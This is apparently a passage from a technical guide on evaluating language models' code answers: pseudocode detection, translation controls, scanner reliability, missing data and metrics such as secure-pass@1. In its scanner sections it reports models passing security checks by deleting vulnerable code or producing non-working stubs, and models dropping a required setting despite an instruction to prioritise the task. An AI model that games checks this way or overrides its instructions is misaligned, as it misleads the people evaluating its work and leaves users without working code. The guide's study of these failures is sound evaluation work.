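Python's parser rejects both lines, but the algorithm is complete, and most programmers could turn it into a short function without making any important decisions. Mathematical notation is complete only if the reader knows what every symbol means. *SciReplicate-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can implement algorithms from research papers. It gives them each algorithm in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, and tells them to search the rest of the paper for the definitions of undefined variables and to look up cited methods in other papers.

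A successful parse shows which tools can process an answer, but not whether its technical content is useful, because text can parse without containing any algorithm. Text that fails to parse can still contain a full algorithm.

### Recognizing pseudocode

A pipeline can combine several signals:

1. Check for a label. The info string may be `pseudocode` or `text`, or the prose may introduce the block as pseudocode.
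2. Parse the block in every candidate language. If all the parsers reject it, look at where the errors are. Broken code often has one or two faults, while pseudocode usually breaks the grammar on many lines. An error-tolerant parser can estimate how much of the text doesn't fit.
3. If the block parses, list the functions it calls that have no definition, import or matching library. Names such as `find_blurry_photos`, which describe most of the task in English, are a strong sign.
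4. Count the functions whose bodies contain only a comment, a description, `pass` or an error meaning "not implemented".

None of these signals is enough on its own. Good programmers also give their helper functions descriptive English names, and ordinary Python projects use empty bodies to define interfaces that other code fills in. Labels are unreliable too. In *Quantifying the Reproducibility of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models*, Lin and Sie (2026) asked two open models for pseudocode. One consistently wrote it, but the other often gave a detailed description in ordinary English.

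The grader should also check whether a real program comes after the pseudocode. *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (2024) describes a prompt that asks for a plain-English solution, then pseudocode, then the final Python. In such an answer, the pseudocode is part of the explanation, and the analyzer needs only the Python. The extra steps made the answers easier to parse but did not significantly improve the model's scores.

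### Choosing how to grade it

When no tool can execute an answer, the simplest choice is to record it as unanalyzable. This adds nothing to the model's text, but it gives a complete algorithm the same label as an empty outline.

A model judge or a human expert can tell those two apart. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) includes a ten-point rubric for a judge that compares pseudocode with a reference program. Half the points are for describing the same implementation, and half are for describing it simply, without unused parts. A security grader would have little use for the simplicity score and often has no reference program.

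Ratings can also be too generous. In *Pseudo2CodeQA* (Rahman, Koana and Danish, 2026), people rated programs that a model had written with the help of pseudocode. On the hard tasks, the programs passed 71% of their tests but received an average of 4.69 out of 5 for correctness. Only one person rated each task, so we can't tell how often raters would disagree. Pseudocode can't be run, so there are no test results to check its ratings against.

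The remaining choice is to have a model translate the pseudocode into a program and then test the program. This suits harmless requests. If a model should decline the request, translation could create a harmful program that didn't exist before, so it is better to have a judge or an expert review the pseudocode.

### Translation from 2019 to 2026

*SPoC* (2019) describes an early system for turning pseudocode into C++. It worked in two steps:

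1. A translation model produced several candidate lines of C++ for each line of pseudocode, each with a probability.
2. A search program combined one candidate per line, starting with the most probable combination, until a program compiled and passed the public tests.

The search was necessary because a single wrong line can stop a program from compiling or passing its tests.

The data set had 18,356 programs for 677 problems. Crowd workers wrote the pseudocode by describing finished programs line by line, so it left out little of the code's detail. For example, "read palabra" described `cin >> palabra;`. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) reports that the descriptions averaged 9.08 words and symbols per line, compared with 7.86 for the code.

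*A Comparative Study on Code Generation with Transformers* (2024) reports that translating each line separately also caused errors in setting up variables, so the study joined all the lines of a program into one input. A grader using a current language model would also enter all the lines together.

Later tests leave more for the translator to work out. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, reports that the best model on *SciReplicate-Bench* solved 39% of 100 tasks. The best score on ResearchCodeBench's 212 machine-learning research tasks was 37.3%. Newer models may do better, but graders will still face the risk that a translation runs but implements a different algorithm from the one in the answer. On ResearchCodeBench, 58.6% of the errors came from code that ran but did the wrong thing.

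*Pseudo2CodeQA* has 300 smaller tasks, each with a description, pseudocode, a reference program and tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.31 out of 5 when it wrote code directly and 4.78 when it wrote pseudocode first as part of a pipeline. But the pipeline also generated and ran tests, and GPT-5 rated the results, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the pseudocode. A cleaner comparison would give the model the description alone, the pseudocode alone or both. The benchmark allows this, but Rahman and colleagues give no results for it.

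### Whose skill the test measures

A translator has to make decisions that the pseudocode leaves open. In the account example, one translator might use bcrypt and another MD5. A scanner would then pass the first program and flag the second, although both came from the same answer. The finding reflects the translator's choice of algorithm, which the model under assessment did not specify.

The same problem affects tests of whether the program works. A strong translator may be able to solve the task even with useless pseudocode or none. If the grader credits that success to the original answer, every model that writes vague outlines will look about as capable as the translator.

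Lin and Sie describe this gap-filling as models' tendency to "brain-fill" missing details. They point out that pseudocode can specify the order of operations but leave numerical conventions and software defaults open.

Their experiment shows how to separate what the text contributes from what the model translating it into code contributes. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet to rebuild the software of a still-unpublished astronomy study, so the models couldn't have memorized it. The software estimates the full spectrum of a distant icy object from a few brightness measurements. On a scale from 0 to 3, all three models scored 0 with only the study's title, 1 with the abstract added and 2 with the full methods.

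The models failed when given only the title, so the later gains must have come from the text. They still made some choices themselves, such as which machine-learning method to use. All three also left out a step that keeps related errors consistent, because the methods text did not mention it. That step was added to the paper before publication. This was a single case, and people assigned the scores by inspecting the programs.

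### The control experiment

A grader can apply the same idea to pseudocode by testing the translator with and without it:

1. Choose a translator, and fix its settings, tools and number of attempts.
2. Give it only the original request, and test the program it writes.
3. In a fresh conversation, give it the request and the pseudocode, and run the same tests.
4. Compare the two results task by task.

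Suppose a model answered 200 requests with pseudocode. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Passes with request only | Fails with request only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with pseudocode | 96 | 44 | 140 |
| Fails with pseudocode | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The translator solved 70% of the 200 tasks with the pseudocode and 55% in the control, where it had only the request. The pseudocode therefore added 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 22 points. Without the control, the grader would report only the 70% success rate, which includes tasks the translator could solve without the pseudocode.

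With the pseudocode, the translator solved 44 of the 90 tasks that it couldn't solve alone, but failed 14 of the 110 that it could. The other 96 tasks were solved both with and without the pseudocode, so they provide almost no evidence about its quality.

A stronger translator might solve 190 tasks from the request alone and 192 with the same pseudocode. The gain would be only one point because the translator had little room to improve. A useful translator often fails when given only the request but can follow clear instructions.

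The grader can count security weaknesses in the same way. It helps to translate each answer several times, because the translator may produce different code each time. If MD5 appears in most translations of the account example but seldom in programs written from the request alone, something in the pseudocode probably leads to its use. If MD5 is equally common in both, it probably comes from the translator.

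Wang and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on a large scale, using prose plans. Each planner wrote three plans for every task, and each coder used all three. They switched off the models' optional reasoning mode. These are results for plans from GPT-5.6 Sol on LiveCodeBench, a set of 175 Python problems:

| Model that wrote the code | Request only | With the plan | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
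| Gemma-3-4B | 18.9% | 26.1% | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6% | 50.1% | 25.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.3% | 71.1% | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 66.9% | 1.2 |

The plans were the same in every row, so the differences in gain come from the models that used them. GPT-5.6 Sol gained almost nothing, probably because it could already work out most of what its own plans contained. Gemma-3-4B gained less than Qwen3-4B, perhaps because it was worse at turning a plan into code.

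### When a plan lowers the score

A prose analysis from a stronger model can also lower a coding model's score. Miller (2026), in *Review Beats Planning*, tested two models on 164 short Python problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which specializes in code, solved 78.0% alone, while the larger general model Qwen3-32B solved 84.1%. When Qwen3-32B wrote a prose analysis and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B then wrote the program, they solved 75.6%.

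Miller examined 15 problems that the coding model solved alone but failed with the advice:

- In seven, the advice suggested a library function and the final code lacked the import.
- In five, the suggested approach was right but the coding model made mistakes in carrying it out.
- In two, the advice covered edge cases that didn't exist and made the code needlessly complex.
- In one, the advice corrected a deliberate misspelling in a parameter's name, so the function no longer matched the required form.

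Almost half of these failures involve a missing import, which a grader could often add during reassembly. Miller's pipeline, rather than the coding model, may have dropped some of these imports, because it extracts function bodies from the answers and could miss import lines written above the function.

The drop may be due to chance, since it amounts to four problems in one run of each setup. The advice also helped with 14 problems that the coding model had failed alone. The difference between 15 and 14 matches the drop on the benchmark's original tests, from 81.1% to 80.5%, but not the larger drop on the stricter tests, so the failure counts probably refer to the original tests.

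Wang and colleagues found stronger evidence that plans can do harm, averaging results over three sets of plans. Qwen3.8-27B's score fell from 58.3% to 50.9% when it used plans from the older Qwen3.5-27B. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 65.1% to 56.6% with its own plans, so plans can do harm even when the same model writes and uses them. Perhaps writing a plan commits the model to an approach before it has worked out the details in code.

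The difference can be negative even when pseudocode has some value, because pseudocode may help with some tasks and mislead the translator on slightly more. A grader should therefore report both numbers.

Miller also had the general model review the finished code and then had the coding model fix the reported bugs. This raised the score to 87.8%, higher than either model achieved alone. If a translation pipeline includes a reviewer or repeated attempts, those steps also add skill, so the request-only test must include them too.

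### How skilled the reader has to be

People write pseudocode for readers who can fill in routine details, so subtracting the translator's contribution may seem unfair. A competent programmer could choose a suitable hash function and write the database call without help, so by that standard an answer can omit both and still be complete. Lin and Sie take a similar view of research papers. If several models can reliably infer a step, it belongs to the field's background knowledge, but if they all miss it, the authors need to write it down.

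This is a reasonable standard, but it makes the result depend on the reader, so the grader has to specify the reader's skill. Stating the model's size isn't enough, because Qwen3-4B gained more than three times as much as Gemma-3-4B from the same plans, though the two are about the same size.

After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B further on code, it solved more problems with and without plans, but the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol's plans fell from 20.2 to 17.3 points.

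On one problem in their study, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B both failed when they wrote code directly. Qwen's plan contained the key idea, which was to sort the numbers and count combinations instead of listing them all. Qwen couldn't implement this plan, but Ministral could, and it supplied the necessary arithmetic itself, so neither model deserves credit for the whole solution.

The translator's model family may also matter. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that, when writing programs for graphics processors, weaker models consistently did better with plans from strong models than with their own, and gained more when both models came from the same family. A grader who compares several models should therefore avoid a translator related to only one of them, or use translators from several families.

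Rankings seem more stable than the size of the gain. In nine of ten comparisons by Wang and colleagues, the same planner gave the best results with every coder in the group. A grader can therefore be more confident about which of two models writes more useful pseudocode than about how useful that pseudocode is.

A clear result includes the translator's name and both scores, for example "Qwen3-4B solved 25% of the tasks from the request alone and 50% with the plan, in one attempt without tools". This shows how useful the plans are to that model. To measure their usefulness to people, the grader would need to run the same comparison with people of known programming experience.

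## What a tool's result says about the original answer

A scanner's report describes the file it received, which is seldom exactly what the model wrote. To conclude from a clean report that the answer is harmless, a grader has to assume six things:

1. The extractor found all the code.
2. The grader assembled the pieces as the model meant.
3. Nothing the grader added or changed hid a weakness or created one.
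4. The tool processed the whole file.
5. The tool can detect the kind of harm in question.
6. The prose does no harm of its own.

If any of these six assumptions is false, the answer may still be harmless, but the clean report is no longer good evidence that it is. If the assumptions are independent, a grader who is 95% sure of each should be only about 74% sure that all six hold.

### From the answer to the file

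A file with missing code tends to scan as clean, so failed extractions make up a larger share of clean reports than of all answers. Suppose extraction fails for 2% of answers, about the rate of broken fences *LatentMD* found on real requests, and every failed file scans as clean. Failed extractions then account for about 2% of clean reports if the scanner flags 10% of the other files, and about 17% if it flags 90%.

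A grader can fairly say that extraction works for nearly every ordinary answer, which is good enough for an average over thousands. But to support a claim about a single answer, someone has to compare the extracted file with the raw answer.

The assumption about assembly is easier to defend because a weaker version is enough. If every plausible assembly gives the same result, the grader doesn't need to know which one was intended. The same approach works for stubs and other completions.

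Repairs are more of a problem when the grader uses the scanner to guide them. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* tested ways of passing a scanner's warnings back to a model so it could fix its code. On the RiskyPy benchmark, the share of programs that worked and had no warnings rose significantly in all twelve combinations of four such methods and three models, but a separate security check confirmed a significant gain in only two.

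A grader who keeps repairing a program until the scanner accepts it has the same problem. Graders should therefore not use the scanner they grade with to reassemble the answer.

### Whether the tool processed the whole file

Scanners report no weaknesses in code they can't parse, so broken code can pass for secure code. One method in that study rewrites a program until Semgrep gives no warnings. With the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, it cut the share of flagged programs from 74.0% to 1.4%, but 52.0% of the final programs had no warnings and didn't work.

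Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) describe a more extreme case in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*. They tested four methods meant to make models write safer code. For one task, one of these methods, CodeGuard+, produced only the import lines and the function header, which passes any security scan.

They also examined tasks where DeepSeek-Coder's original program worked but was insecure, while the new version scanned as secure but no longer worked. Depending on the method, 60% to 92% of the new versions had simply lost the vulnerable code. A few contained junk such as "task task task", which Python can't parse.

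An empty function is harmless, so the clean report is correct about the file. But the report is not evidence that the model can write secure code.

This is the easiest of the six assumptions to check, because tools often log parse errors and partial scans. For a sandbox run, the equivalent is a list of the lines that ran.

### How much the tools miss

Three recent studies compared scanners with a separate judgment of the same programs.

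*Static Analysis Guidance* used BaxBench, a benchmark that runs server applications and attacks them with real exploits. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote 166 working applications for the benchmark's Python tasks, and exploits succeeded against 41.0% of them. Semgrep flagged 32.4% of the exploitable applications and about 36% of the others (calculated from the published rates), so its flags did not help distinguish exploitable applications from the rest.

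In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) re-examined programs that GPT-4o had written, reviewed and improved for the study by Bruni and colleagues. One reviewer labelled all 1,080 programs by hand, and a second checked 108 of them.

The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure, and Semgrep rated 60% secure. These totals are close only because Semgrep's false alarms and misses were almost equal in number. Semgrep was right about 65% of the programs. CodeQL rated 80% of the programs secure and was right about 61% of all programs.

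Semgrep found 54% of the vulnerable programs, and 52% of its flags were correct. CodeQL found 34%, and 67% of its flags were correct. These figures imply about 63% agreement for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, which don't quite match the agreement rates above. The labels cover only the one weakness each task was designed to provoke, so a program labelled secure may have others.

Dai and colleagues ran three scanners on the same programs. CodeQL rated 99% of GPT-4o's answers to one set of tasks as secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 64%. They then checked 44 programs from a different model by hand, although their published counts add up to 42. Of the 21 vulnerable programs, CodeQL missed 19, Bandit 18 and Bearer 12.

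Some of the misses in these studies are debatable. In one example, CodeQL didn't flag a function that runs a shell script without checking its contents, but the task had asked for a function that runs a script the user provides. Whether this is a weakness depends on who can choose the script.

The table shows how a scan result changes the probability that a program is vulnerable. The figures in the last column, and some of the others, are calculated from published rates or counts. The first three rows are for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

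| Programs and scanner | Vulnerable overall | Vulnerable if flagged | Vulnerable if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, Semgrep | 41% | 39% | 42% |
| SecEvalPlus, Semgrep and Bandit | 62% | 75% | 61% |
| RiskyPy, Semgrep and Bandit | 45% | 48% | 27% |
| GPT-4o programs, Semgrep | 39% | 52% | 30% |
| GPT-4o programs, CodeQL | 39% | 67% | 32% |
| Hand-checked sample, Bearer | 50% | 60% | 44% |
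| Hand-checked sample, CodeQL | 50% | 100% (2 of 2) | 48% |

In the GPT-4o study, a clean report lowered the probability of the target weakness from 39% to about 30%. That drop is some evidence of security, but far too little to call a program secure. RiskyPy shows the largest drop, but only 22 of its programs had no flag, and its developers chose tasks with solutions that scanners tend to flag. Its vulnerability labels also came from a language model.

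Semgrep and Bandit share rules for several common patterns, so clean reports from both are weaker evidence of safety than clean reports from two independent scanners would be.

If a scanner parsed the whole file, a clean report can support the narrow claim that the file contains none of the patterns in that version of the rule set. That may be enough for a grader who only wants to know whether a model still uses MD5 for passwords.

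### Careless code and malicious purpose

All of this evidence is about carelessly written code. It doesn't show how well any tool recognizes a program with a malicious purpose, which is the information needed for a refusal evaluation.

Whether code is vulnerable and whether it is malicious are largely independent. A carefully written malicious program may have no weaknesses, so a vulnerability scanner would report it as clean. A shop's website may have several injection flaws but no malicious purpose. Purpose can also depend on facts outside the code. A script that deletes old logs is routine maintenance on the user's own server, but on someone else's it may destroy evidence.

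Antivirus services detect malicious programs partly by comparing files with known examples, so they may miss newly generated code that doesn't resemble those examples. Measuring how much they miss requires a set of programs that people have already labelled.

Email security has a similar problem. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) notes that people in the field rarely count the malicious messages a rule misses, because they don't know what got through. The paper's accuracy score uses only the messages that a rule flags.

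Running a script in a sandbox can show that it deletes files. A person or a model judge still has to read the request and the surrounding prose to decide whether the model should have written it.

### Advice in the prose

Code can pass a scan even when the prose around it includes advice that would make it insecure. Suppose a model writes a secure script for downloading a file and adds, "If you get a certificate error, set `verify=False`." That setting turns off the check that the server is genuine. Most extractors drop the advice because it is a short snippet inside a sentence, so the scanner never receives it.

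One could reply that the program as written is still secure, because the user has to make that change. A grader can reasonably assess only the code, but should then report "no weaknesses found in the code" and make no claim about the answer.

### When the tool reports a weakness

A positive finding needs less support in one respect. It can be right even if the extractor missed half the program or the parser skipped part of the file, because one vulnerable line is enough. But it has assumptions of its own:

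| Assumption | How it can fail | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote the flagged line | The line belongs to a stub | A record of where each line came from |
| The line is in the final version | A later block replaces it | The prose, or a second assembly |
| The model recommends the code | The answer shows it as a mistake to avoid | The prose |
| No addition created the finding | The grader guessed the wrong type for a variable | Another plausible completion |
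| The code has the weakness | The rule matches a harmless pattern | A human review or a security test |
| The weakness matters in this program | The task requires the flagged behavior | The request |

The last row explains many of Semgrep's false alarms on BaxBench. The applications run in containers and must accept outside connections so that the tests can reach them. Semgrep's rule against this setting produced the most frequent alert. Disabling the rule would remove those false alarms, but it wouldn't help Semgrep find more of the exploitable applications.

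The same rule can make a live security test misleading. When models received the warning, they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of applications that the exploits could break fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, probably in large part because the exploits could no longer reach the servers. The share of working applications also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%.

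Model judges can raise even more false alarms. In the hand-checked sample, Llama 3.3 70B flagged every program, secure or not. Qwen2.5-72B missed only one vulnerable program but wrongly flagged 18 of the 21 secure ones. In one case, it flagged a program for leaking private data through its logs, although the program didn't log anything. Both judges are old, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms.

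A grader can make findings more credible by counting only those that two tools agree on. In the study by Firouzi and Ghafari, 76% of the findings shared by Semgrep and CodeQL were correct, compared with 52% and 67% for the tools alone. But the shared findings identified only 30% of the vulnerable programs.

### Answers that no tool could process

Answers that no tool could analyze are missing data. Counting them as clean assumes that none has a weakness, and leaving them out assumes that they resemble the rest. Refusals belong in a separate category because the grader knows why there is no result.

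Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with code. The tools analyze 700 of them and flag 70, so the rate is 10% among the analyzed answers. For the other 300, the grader can calculate the two extremes:

- If the tools would have flagged none of them, the rate for all 1,000 is 70 / 1,000 = 7%.
- If the tools would have flagged all of them, it is (70 + 300) / 1,000 = 37%.

Without more information, the result could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. The range is wide because 30% of the data is missing, and analyzing more answers with the same failure rate wouldn't narrow it.

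The grader can estimate the rate for the 300 answers from a small sample. Suppose the grader picks 50 of them at random and reassembles them by hand, and the scanner flags ten. The best estimate for all 300 is then 20%, or 60 answers, which makes the overall rate 13%, with a 95% range of roughly 10% to 17%.

This is still the rate at which the tool flags answers, which can differ from the rate of actual weaknesses. If the tool had the accuracy that Firouzi and Ghafari measured for CodeQL, about 47 of the 70 flags would be correct. Those 47 would be 34% of the vulnerable programs, so the true total would be about 138 of the 700, or 20%. With Semgrep's figures, the same calculation gives 10%. Both tools' accuracy would probably differ on other answers, but the gap shows how much a tool's errors can affect the estimate.

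The missing answers often come disproportionately from certain models. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) gave ten models 84 C and C++ tasks, once with a neutral instruction and once with one that stressed security. CodeQL could analyze only files that compiled, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 2 and CodeLlama had the most files that didn't. With the security instruction, Llama 2 produced only 62 of the 84 files.

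Shahid and colleagues calculate the vulnerability rate by dividing the number of vulnerable files by the number of generated files. A file that didn't compile therefore lowers a model's CodeQL rate just as a clean one does.

This also makes it hard to tell whether the security instruction helped. Across all ten models, the number of different weakness types that CodeQL found fell from 37 to 29 with the instruction, which could partly reflect how much code it could analyze. Snyk Code, another scanner, found 12 types with the instruction and 10 without it. Shahid and colleagues published the list of files that didn't compile, with the error messages.

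### How missing answers reverse a ranking

Unequal failure rates can make the less secure model look safer. In this invented example, two models each give 1,000 answers, and the scanner makes no mistakes. Model A gives 120 answers with a weakness, and Model B gives 160.

The pipeline loses 50 of A's answers, including 6 with a weakness. It loses 300 of B's because B splits its longer programs into many blocks. Long programs have more weaknesses, so 90 of those 300 answers have one. The scanner therefore flags 114 of A's 950 remaining answers and 70 of B's 700. Another 700 of A's programs and 500 of B's pass their tests and are not flagged.

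| Measure | Model A | Model B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share with a weakness | 12.0% | 16.0% | A |
| Flagged / analyzed | 12.0% | 10.0% | B |
| Flagged / all answers | 11.4% | 7.0% | B |
| Possible range for all answers | 11.4% to 16.4% | 7.0% to 37.0% | Undecided |
| Working and not flagged / all answers | 70.0% | 50.0% | A |

If the pipeline had lost B's answers at random, the scanner would have flagged about 112 of the remaining 700, which is the correct 16%. Dropping lost answers distorts the rate only when the pipeline's failures are related to the weaknesses. The grader usually can't rule that out, since long and complicated programs are harder both to reassemble and to secure.

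The last row ranks the models correctly, but the gap is too large because B's score includes failures caused by the pipeline. If the grader recovered the lost answers and most of the secure ones worked, the scores might be 74% and 68%.

### Choosing what to divide by

Published studies differ in how they treat invalid code. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, drop it. Their security ratio is:

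secure programs / (all programs − programs that don't compile − duplicates)

This ratio measures how often a model's valid code is secure, and it avoids rewarding broken code. But it doesn't show how much code was invalid, and dropping duplicates can put it far from the rate at which users would get secure code. Suppose a model answers the same request 25 times, with 20 identical insecure programs and five different secure ones. Removing the 19 duplicates leaves six programs, so the ratio is 5/6, or 83%, but a user who asks once gets a secure program only 20% of the time.

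The alternative is to count invalid code as a failure. Secure-pass@1 is the share of answers that pass every test and have no detected weakness. Broken code, empty functions and insecure programs all fail. If a model gives n answers to a task and c of them succeed, the usual formula for the probability that at least one of k answers succeeds is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With three successes in ten answers, the result is 30% for k = 1 and 92% for k = 5. The figure for k = 1 is usually the relevant one for security, because most users run the first program they get and can't tell which of five is secure.

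Dai and colleagues consider secure-pass too strict, since a program that fails one test may need only a small fix. Their measure, SAFE, gives an insecure program 0 and a secure program (eᵖ − 1) / (e − 1), where p is the share of tests it passes. A secure program that passes half its tests scores 0.38.

The result depends heavily on the measure. CodeQL rated GPT-4o's answers 99% secure, but the same answers scored 38% on secure-pass@1 and 48% on SAFE, which both required a clean report from all three scanners.

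Checking whether the programs work can also reverse the conclusion about a security method. PromSec raised the share of GPT-3.5's programs that Bandit rated secure from 75% to 85%. But fewer of the programs worked, and secure-pass@1, which counts only programs that are both secure and working, fell from 32% to 24%.

Some studies test whether code is secure on one set of tasks and whether it works on another, then combine the two scores. Sun and colleagues do this with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. It penalizes a method that makes code secure by breaking it, but it can't show whether the secure programs also work, which requires testing the same answers for both.

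A refusal evaluation counts a working malicious program as a success, so if invalid code counts as a failure, every extraction error makes the model look safer. A grader should report separately how many answers complied with the request and how many contained code that ran.

### What to record and publish

A reader can check the assumptions behind a result only if the grader kept the evidence. For every answer, the record should include:

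- The raw answer, with the request and the reason generation stopped.
- Every change to the code and where it came from.
- Every plausible assembly, with its own result.
- The tool's version, rule set and warnings, including parse errors and partial scans.

For the customer-lookup answer from the section on assembly, the changes would be:

| Change | Origin | Effect on the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the original query | The answer's instruction to replace the line | Removed an SQL injection |
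| Added `import sqlite3` | The answer's first sentence | Let a data-flow analyzer recognize the database call |
| Left out the sample output | The grader's rule for expected output | None |

Changes that come from a fixed rule, another model or the grader's guess need more scrutiny than changes based on the answer's own text, which are easy to defend, so the record should state where each change came from. If a different model translated pseudocode into the program, the record should also include the control result.

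Researchers should record even formatting changes. Dai and colleagues corrected the indentation in most of the code that CodeGuard+ produced with two models before testing it. This was a sensible way to check whether the code could work, but it may have changed what some of the programs do.

The grader should count failures at each stage across the whole evaluation. If 300 answers are missing, those counts show whether 200 were lost during extraction, which is a fault in the pipeline, or 200 had syntax errors that the model wrote, which is a result about the model.

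The grader should also check by hand a random sample from each of the flagged, clean and unanalyzable groups, because checking only flagged answers can't reveal what the tool missed. If a review of 60 clean answers finds no weakness, the true rate of weak answers in the clean group is probably below about 5% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

Reviewers need a narrow question to agree reliably. In *Static Analysis Guidance*, two experienced engineers judged whether each of 50 programs contained any exploitable weakness. They agreed on only 33, and one rated 30 programs secure and the other 17. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one named weakness per program and reached a kappa of 0.94, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.
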